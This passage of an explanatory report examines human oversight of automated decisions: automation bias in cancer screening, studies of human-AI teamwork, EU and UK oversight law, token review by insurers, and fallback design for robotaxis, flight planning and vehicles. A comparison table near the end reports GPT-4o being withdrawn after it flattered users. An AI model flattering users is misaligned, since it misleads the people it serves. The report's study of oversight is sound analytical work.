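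*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another experiment that did include that comparison. In this eye-tracking study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it tested the situation that matters most for deferral, in which the software gives no warning.

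This result can be reconciled with the Swedish one. Suppose software flags 85 of 100 cancers, and radiologists find 74 per cent of those 85 unaided and 90 per cent with a prompt. Suppose also that they find the other 15 at the rates from the eye-tracking study.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software |
|---|---|---|
| Found among 85 flagged cancers | 63 | 76.5 |
| Found among 15 missed by the software | 10.7 | 5.9 |
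| Total out of 100 | about 74 | about 82 |

The radiologists find about nine more cancers overall, even though they now miss five that they would have found alone. A trial that reports only totals would show a clear benefit. But the women with those five cancers would have been better off without the software, and theirs are the outlying cases that human review is supposed to catch.

Swedish radiologists did often overrule the software when it rated a scan as high-risk. Among the first 40,000 women in the software group, 490 had scans in the highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301 despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. These decisions do not show how carefully they read a scan that scored 2, since accepting a low-risk score requires no action.

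### Attempts to reduce automation bias

In an article from the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are sensible, and some laws now require organisations to address automation bias, but there is little evidence that such measures work.

Training did not prevent the problem in one randomised trial. Sánchez describes how 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with a language model available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

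The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. A meta-analysis of experiments from 2020 to 2023 found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Its 2026 follow-up found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both results are about overall performance, which an explanation could improve while also making wrong advice more persuasive. Sánchez warns that explanations a program generates after its prediction may raise trust without helping a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

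Changing the order of work may be more promising. A radiologist who has not yet seen the software's answer cannot be biased by it. The Swedish readers looked at each scan before switching on the marks, though they already knew the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without any AI result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' first opinions independent of the software, but it does not reduce the number of readings they do.

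Replacing the software's advice with a colleague's would not remove the bias. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Ordinary double reading has a similar weakness, because the second radiologist at the Swedish clinics could see the first one's assessment.

### Whether people and machines do better together

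Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

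When people were better than AI to begin with, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when AI was better, adding people made the results worse than AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show this difference, even though the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

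Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, which is how organisations usually arrange human review.

Most of those experiments predate today's chat models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and found a similar pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller number of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI underperformed the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. A medical trial described by Sánchez fits this pattern. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per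 cent.

These results support a serious objection to human review. If a machine is better on average, people who can overrule it may add more errors than they remove. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *b* the share of its correct decisions that they change to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*re* > *b*(1 − *e*)

Suppose that reviewers correct 60 per cent of the machine's errors, which is generous in view of the experiments on automation bias.

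| Machine's error rate | Correct decisions that reviewers can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |

As the machine improves, reviewers whose skill stays the same go from helpful to harmful. When the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they introduce more errors than they fix if they spoil more than about 6 in 10,000 correct decisions.

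The objection is strong against reviewers who look at every case with the same information as the machine, but weaker where they have other evidence. In the Swedish trial, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 9 or below were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump, whereas the software had only the images. Counting errors also treats all mistakes as equal. A programme may accept several needless recalls to find one more cancer, so reviewers can be worth having even if they increase total mistakes.

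MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot fully answer the objection, but the scores allow a rough comparison. If the software had recalled every woman with a score of 10 among the first 40,000, it would have recalled 2,875 women and found at least 208 cancers. The radiologists working with it recalled 861 women and found 244 cancers. On these figures, people improved the results considerably. The software could have found more than 208, because radiologists may have cleared some women with a score of 10 who did have cancer. Newer software may also need less help.

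Dividing the work may be better than having people check all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this comparison does not prove that the division caused the improvement. A deferral rule divides the work this way if it sends people the cases they judge better than the machine does. Sending them more cases than they can handle would cause delays like those in the San Francisco blackout.

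### Losing the skill to take over

Human review also helps only if the reviewers stay good at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is often harder than the original job, because something unusual has gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, and they are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens.

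Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where many operators had learned to run the process by hand before it was automated. Their successors would not have that experience. The more reliable the system, the less often its operators practise manual control, so operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator, but a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

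A 2025 study of colonoscopy tested this argument in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues, whose results Sánchez reports, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at procedures done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after.

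A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it may have causes other than the software. Sánchez objects that the study was not randomised and covered only short periods in one country, so the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could explain the fall. For example, if doctors started using the software for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer to find. Even if the software was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that might fade within days, but nobody tested them again after a period without the software.

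MASAI provides some evidence that using the software part of the time doesn't dull radiologists' skills. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans with the software or without it, so they did roughly half their sessions unaided. In the unaided group they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. If their skills had declined, that rate should have fallen. The comparison is rough and could have missed a small decline, and it doesn't cover radiologists who always use the software. But it fits Bainbridge's advice that people should keep practising by hand.

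The software could still benefit patients overall even if doctors lose skill by using it. In two randomised trials that Sánchez summarises, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever the software is off, patients as a whole still gain unless it is off for well over half of all procedures. This is only a rough guide because the hospitals differed. But doctors would be a less effective fallback when the software breaks down, finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than they used to.

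It would also make an existing deferral rule wrong. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the rule's fixed figure for the reviewer's accuracy with their current accuracy. Suppose software is 90 per cent sure of a case and review costs nothing. The case should go to a reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time, but not to one whose accuracy has fallen to 85 per cent. Updating the rule avoids bad referrals now, but it gives the reviewer fewer cases to practise on, so their accuracy may fall further.

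Random audits could provide some of the missing practice, since auditors read scans without the software. But the 100 audits a month in the earlier example would give each of the Swedish trial's 16 radiologists only about six scans a month, or seven minutes of reading. For radiologists to maintain their skill, a clinic would probably have to set aside whole sessions without the software and accept that they may find fewer cancers in those sessions.

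## What the law requires of human review

From August 2028, the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee software that reads mammograms. Most of the duties in this 2024 law concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, such as to sort job applicants, score borrowers or decide who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check, as many medical devices do.

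### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant for the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which is close to the Blueprint's reasoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to enable overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

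- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

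Knowing about automation bias is only weak protection against it. As the previous section described, wrong advice misled even physicians who had trained in AI. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors the overseers catch. A strict regulator might find that duty in Article 9, which requires testing to ensure that a system meets all the requirements in the same part of the Act. Those requirements include effective oversight, so a provider arguably has to test the overseers along with the software.

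The stop button is useful only where stopping is safe. For a system that pays unemployment benefits, a halt means that nobody gets paid.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with Michigan's investigators, the second check adds little if it only repeats the first. The Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who may already have formed an opinion. However, national or EU law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

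### Testing and backup plans

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. This prevents the provider from seeing the results first and then declaring them good enough. But the Act lets the provider choose any threshold that suits the system's purpose. By the 3/*n* rule, a provider that promises at most one failure in 1,000 cases needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, while one that promises at most one in 50 needs only 150.

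The provider also has to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unexpected scenarios are, by definition, not among these risks. The Act addresses them once the system is in use, by requiring the provider to collect data on it and reassess the risks.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is permitted but not required. The article also does not require a backup to differ from the main system, and an identical copy, like the one that failed at NATS, is still a form of redundancy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify further legal problems with these provisions.

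Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when they follow the instructions. But a backup is optional, so a benefits office could have to switch off its software without having prepared a replacement.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. *Article 113* of the amended Act sets most of the dates below.

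| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight, testing and robustness duties for high-risk uses |
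| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk products |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The postponement has confused some companies about the duties that began on time, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL urged its members in 2026 to check whether the transparency rules cover them. The regulation also relaxed the duty on staff knowledge, so organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

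The rules are lenient for older systems. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them significantly, though most software changes too often for that to work for long.

### The right to a human in data protection law

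Michigan's MiDAS might fall outside the AI Act because a recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act covers some expert systems, however. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has no such limit. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

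The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a real part before the decision is made. If nobody does, the affected person can ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

Organisations have an incentive to add a person to the process just to escape Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), warns that they cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count.

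In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began in Germany, where a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

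The judges were trying to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain anything, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it.

The ruling depends on the factual finding about what banks did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). How people use a score is a better test than their job title, but it is hard to apply when the software is good. Suppose a program is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and careful reviewers catch 60 per cent of its errors without adding any. They will overrule it in only 1.2 per cent of cases and agree with it in the other 98.8 per cent. Someone who approves everything agrees with it 100 per cent of the time, so agreement alone does not distinguish careful reviewers well from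 those who approve everything.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but talks had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, the existing text applies.

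### Britain and the United States

Britain has already moved away from a general prohibition with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Most of the protection therefore comes after the decision, and Michigan's appeals show that much can go wrong at that stage.

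The British law does improve the definition by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature no longer exempts a decision from the rules, even on a literal reading. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Earlier guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, cites the European view that a reviewer must be able to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person affected supplies. This last condition would have helped Michigan's claimants, whose payslips were better evidence than anything in the agency's database.

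In the United States, the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It does not cover private lenders or insurers. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe. People harmed by a decision should get a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

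An agency that cannot meet these conditions is supposed to stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a condition in writing, for example if compliance would seriously impede the agency's work. The memorandum is broader than Article 22 in one way, because it still covers a system when a person signs the decision, if the system's output remains a principal basis for that decision.

### Doctors who signed in seconds

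Human review can exist in name only, even where the law requires it. In many American states, a doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna did this, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

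At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it was possible to submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

The documents are good evidence of how fast the doctors worked, but they do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and a mismatch between two codes may often be a sound reason not to pay. Cigna disputed the report as biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for speeding up payment of common, low-cost claims, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. A denial at that stage can still leave a patient with an unexpected bill. Patients have sued, alleging that Cigna broke its promise that a doctor would judge medical necessity. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue, without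 finding that the allegations are true.

The claims against UnitedHealth, another insurer, involve pressure on staff as well as speed. One of its companies used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not decide coverage. Families suing the company allege an error rate of 90 per cent, but they base this on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. As in Michigan, people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the rate for all denials was probably lower.

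Uber dismissed several drivers after software flagged them for fraud, and argued that staff had reviewed the flags. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and treated the dismissals as automated decisions. It mattered that Uber had the burden of proof, because an outsider can rarely show that a review was only symbolic, whereas a company that really reviews cases should have records of reviewers changing some of the results.

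### Ben Green's criticism

Better enforcement would catch reviewers who take 1.2 seconds, but Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that it would not solve the main problem, because many people who try to oversee an algorithm properly still fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some let officials disagree with the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concludes that all of them rely on abilities that research has not shown people to have. People defer to wrong outputs, overrule correct ones, and cannot reliably tell whether an output is right.

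Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer an objection to its algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score whose maker kept its workings secret, partly because the judges remained free to disagree with it. If something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the official who accepted the algorithm's output.

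In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) reached a similar conclusion from five older cases, including Europe's rules on automated decisions. Lawmakers often made a value less secure when they tried to protect it by simply adding a person to an automated process or removing one. Drawing on Bainbridge's work on industrial operators, Jones argued that the law should consider how people and machines depend on each other.

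Green's remedy would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

An agency could test its human review by putting known errors in 40 of 400 old cases and asking its staff to review them all as usual. If the staff caught 24 of the 40, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Someone who approved everything would catch none, so this test distinguishes real review from token review far better than the rate at which staff agree with the system. At 15 minutes a case, the test would take only 100 hours of work, as long as Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 denials. The result would probably overstate how well the staff normally do, since people who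 know they are in a trial tend to be more careful.

### The replies

Some reviewers do well, as the Swedish radiologists did. Their success is a reason not to give up on human review, but it is compatible with Green's proposal, since a screening programme with results like theirs could pass the first stage.

A stronger objection is that the proposal favours whatever an agency does now. Officials who decide cases by hand have seldom had to prove that they do it well. If they wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants and a new system would wrongly refuse 5 per cent, each month spent on hearings and approval leaves more people wrongly refused. An agency could reduce this harm by running the system on a small share of cases while it gathers evidence. It would also have to repeat the work after large changes to the software, which could be a burden if updates came every month.

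In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A person in an automated process can correct errors, but can also give reasons, bear responsibility, or treat someone with the respect owed to a human being. The scholars say lawmakers should decide which of these jobs they want done, because a person suited to one may be useless for another.

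The argument from dignity is that someone who loses a home or a job should be able to explain themselves to a person who can understand what the loss means. On this view, a hearing has value even if the judge is no more accurate than the software. Many people seem to want such a hearing even when they don't expect to win. But the argument doesn't justify having a doctor sign 50 denials in ten seconds, because that doctor listens to nobody. It is a much stronger argument for giving a hearing to people who ask for one than for having an official silently check every output.

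In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that dignity requires a human decision and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Huq's doubt is reasonable where reviewers make results worse, because someone wrongly refused benefits still goes without the money even if a person heard their case politely. The conflict between human review and accuracy is smaller if reviewers on appeal can overturn refusals but not approvals. They may then wrongly grant some claims, but they cannot increase the number of people wrongly refused.

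It seems right that a person should be accountable for a decision that ruins someone, and software can't be ashamed, dismissed or sued. But the person closest to the decision is often a junior employee with a quota and no power to change the program. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that it is better to hold the company that controls the score responsible, because it gives that company the duty to explain. In Michigan, the equivalent would have been to hold the officials who approved the averaging rule accountable, and not only the investigator who applied it to a roofer's wages.

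## Matching a fallback to each known kind of failure

The EU's AI Act permits backup plans for high-risk systems but does not explain how to design them. Safety engineers design them by listing the ways a system can fail and deciding in advance what should happen in each case.

The list of failure classes comes mainly from hazard analysis, incidents and near misses. In *hazard analysis*, engineers work out what could go wrong before anything has. They also study incidents, including those at other organisations, and near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it does serious harm. Waymo's hotline gave a warning of this kind six months before the San Francisco blackout.

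For each failure class, the owner then settles how people will notice the failure, what the safe state is, who or what takes over, how quickly and for how many cases at once, how to undo the error, and how to rehearse. The owner of the office building with the card reader might fill in two classes like this:

| | Power cut | Record missing from the database |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Alarm from a backup battery | A refused card and a call to the manager |
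| Safe state | Doors open from inside but not from the street | Door stays locked, intercom works |
| Who takes over | Manager with a mechanical key | Manager, after checking the person's identity |
| Speed and capacity | 5 minutes a door | 5 minutes a person |
| Undoing the error | Check who came in while the readers were off | Restore the record and look for others lost the same way |
| Rehearsal | Switch off the power one evening every three months | Remove a volunteer's record without telling the manager |

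The manager works at the same speed in both columns, but a power cut affects every door at once. In a building with 30 doors, people at the last one would wait two and a half hours, so the owner should leave a key on each floor. The safe state also depends on the door. The roof terrace door should open when the system is uncertain, because a trapped employee is more likely than a burglar on the roof.

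### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often draw up the list by *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a standard method for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. They take the parts of a system one at a time, ask how each could fail, and follow the effects forward to the whole system. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, applies the method to a driverless train with a camera watching its doors. Two entries might look like this, with invented severity scores out of 10:

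| Failure of the camera system | Effect | Possible cause | How to detect it | Action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person in the door | Door closes on a passenger | Poor light | Pressure sensor in the door | Door reopens by itself | 9 |
| Reports a person who is not there | Train cannot leave | Sticker on the platform | Door stays open too long | Remote operator looks and overrides | 3 |

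The first failure can injure someone within a second, so the fallback has to be automatic. The second only delays the train, so a person has time to look.

Usually nobody can say why a machine learning model got a particular picture wrong, so the chapter advises designers to treat the model as a part that may fail at any time for unknown reasons. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) still includes the causes in its analysis. Measures taken during design, such as collecting better training data, act on those causes, while measures taken during operation, such as rejecting pictures unlike any in the training data, stop the remaining errors from doing harm. A fallback works during operation, so its designer often doesn't need to know the cause of an error.

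A related method, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), gives analysts a list of prompts to apply to each part, such as "more", "late" and "before". If analysts apply "late" to a remote agent's reply to a robotaxi, they must ask what the waiting cars will do. If they apply "before" to the exit point in a flight plan, they get an exit that comes before the entry, which is what shut down the NATS system. Such a problem is much easier to notice afterwards, and many of the other combinations would have been pointless. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that none of these methods can guarantee a complete list.

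### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

A car can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, for example because its camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards of this kind.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains what the standard requires for each group. The examples here are invented ones about automatic emergency braking.

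| Scenario | Example | Engineers' task |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | A stopped car on a dry, straight road | Confirm that the car brakes |
| Known and hazardous | A steel bridge that the radar mistakes for a stopped car | Change the design until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown and hazardous | A life-size picture of a car on the back of a van, before anyone has reported it | Show by statistical testing that the total risk is low enough |
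| Unknown and safe | An unusual trailer that the software happens to handle well | None |

Once a driver reports the van, it moves from the third row to the second. Manufacturers have to keep watching for such reports after the car goes on sale. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the number of scenarios in a group does not measure its risk, because one common scenario may do more harm than a thousand rare ones.

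Statistics can limit the risk from unknown scenarios without identifying them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from the standard, in which the hazard is a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind. The standard's example requires that this happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover *M* kilometres a year and have *A* such collisions, the limit is one unjustified stop in every

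*B* = *M* / *A*

kilometres. With 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions (both invented), *B* is 2 million kilometres. By the 3/*n* rule, test cars would have to drive 6 million kilometres without an unjustified stop. It doesn't matter whether a bridge or a van would have caused the stop, because the test counts them all.

As with any such test, the result holds only for the conditions and software the engineers tested. Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten these tests and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

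A low failure rate also doesn't determine what the car should do when a failure happens. ISO 21448 has clauses on restricting what a car may do and on handing control to someone else. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of the conditions it was designed for. A revision of the standard is at an early stage. The project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) lists July 2026 as the start of drafting. The revision's scope includes remote assistance that can lead to hazards, which would cover agents like Waymo's.

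### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona turned so hard that he lost consciousness. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

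*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor watches the system and a backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to cross a safety limit. The main controller here was a person, but it is often software too complex to verify. The backup has to be simple enough for engineers to verify, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also requires this.

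The monitor must act before the system crosses the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, but no controller can save it. If a car travels at speed *v* and its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with brakes that take off 8 metres a second every second, this is 25 metres. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, it needs 2 metres more.

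The guarantee follows by induction, as in the proof for Dijkstra's multiplier. The car starts at a point where it can still stop. At each step, the monitor lets a command through only if the car could still stop afterwards, and otherwise it applies the brakes. The car therefore never gets too close to the wall to stop. The proof makes no assumption about the main controller, so it holds even if that controller fails for a reason nobody foresaw.

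Engineers can also update the main software without repeating the safety argument, whereas under Littlewood's cautious rule they would have to restart the count of clean tests from zero. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation the main promise of the approach, but finds that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions the separation requires.

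Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model. On ice, the same car might slow by only 1 metre per second each second. If the monitor brakes 25 metres from the wall, the car hits it at nearly 19 metres per second, hardly slower than before it braked. Engineers could assume ice everywhere, but the monitor would then brake 200 metres from every obstacle, even on a dry road.

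The monitor also depends on its sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for obstacles in a driverless car's laser scans. At a distance *x*, it is certain to detect only obstacles at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. For example, if *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 20 centimetres, it is certain to detect a 40-centimetre-high tyre only within 20 metres. To be sure of stopping for the tyre, the car could drive no faster than about 64 kilometres an hour, even if it reacted instantly.

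The earlier version of this monitor detects objects in the road but cannot identify them, and it can respond only with a full stop. The monitor can slow the car's progress considerably even when the main software has no fault. Bansal and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the main software generate a second plan within the monitor's limits before the monitor brakes.

Runtime assurance works best where engineers can measure the harm. A monitor can calculate the distance to a wall, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a chat model is flattering someone or whether a roofer meant to deceive Michigan's unemployment agency.

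### Six cases compared

The capacity in the first row dates from February 2026, two months after the blackout.

| Case | Failure class expected | Failure class met | Fallback | Capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco robotaxis | Small power cuts | Blackout in nearly a third of the city | Remote agents | About 70 for 3,000 cars | Cars stalled, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes |
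| UK flight plans | Hardware faults, lost connections | Logic error | Identical backup, then typing by hand | 60 plans an hour by hand, against 700 to 800 | No reported safety incidents, but a quarter of flights did not operate |
| GPT-4o | Misuse, poor test scores | Flattery | Return to the older version | All users in about 24 hours | Full withdrawal about five days after release |
| Michigan fraud findings | Isolated mistakes | A wrong rule applied to everyone | Appeal | 4,955 cases resolved | About 44,000 wrong findings never reached an appeal |
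| Mail ballots | Genuine signatures that do not match | The same | An official, then the voter | Limited by staff and election deadlines | Depends on how many voters respond |
| Swedish mammograms | Scans without a score | The same, 342 times | Two radiologists | Enough for all 342 | Radiologists read them in the usual way |

The fallbacks mostly worked for the kind of failure they were built for. Waymo's agents had coped with smaller power cuts, and the Michigan claimants who appealed usually won. Problems arose when the failure was of another kind or affected far more people at once. The Swedish fallback dealt with the easiest case, because a missing score is obvious.

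A person is a realistic fallback only if they can understand the case and act within the time available, which varied widely. In the F-16 there were only seconds, too few for the instructor's warnings to work. NATS had four hours of stored flight plans, election offices have until a legal deadline, and Michigan could have waited another month before accusing anyone.

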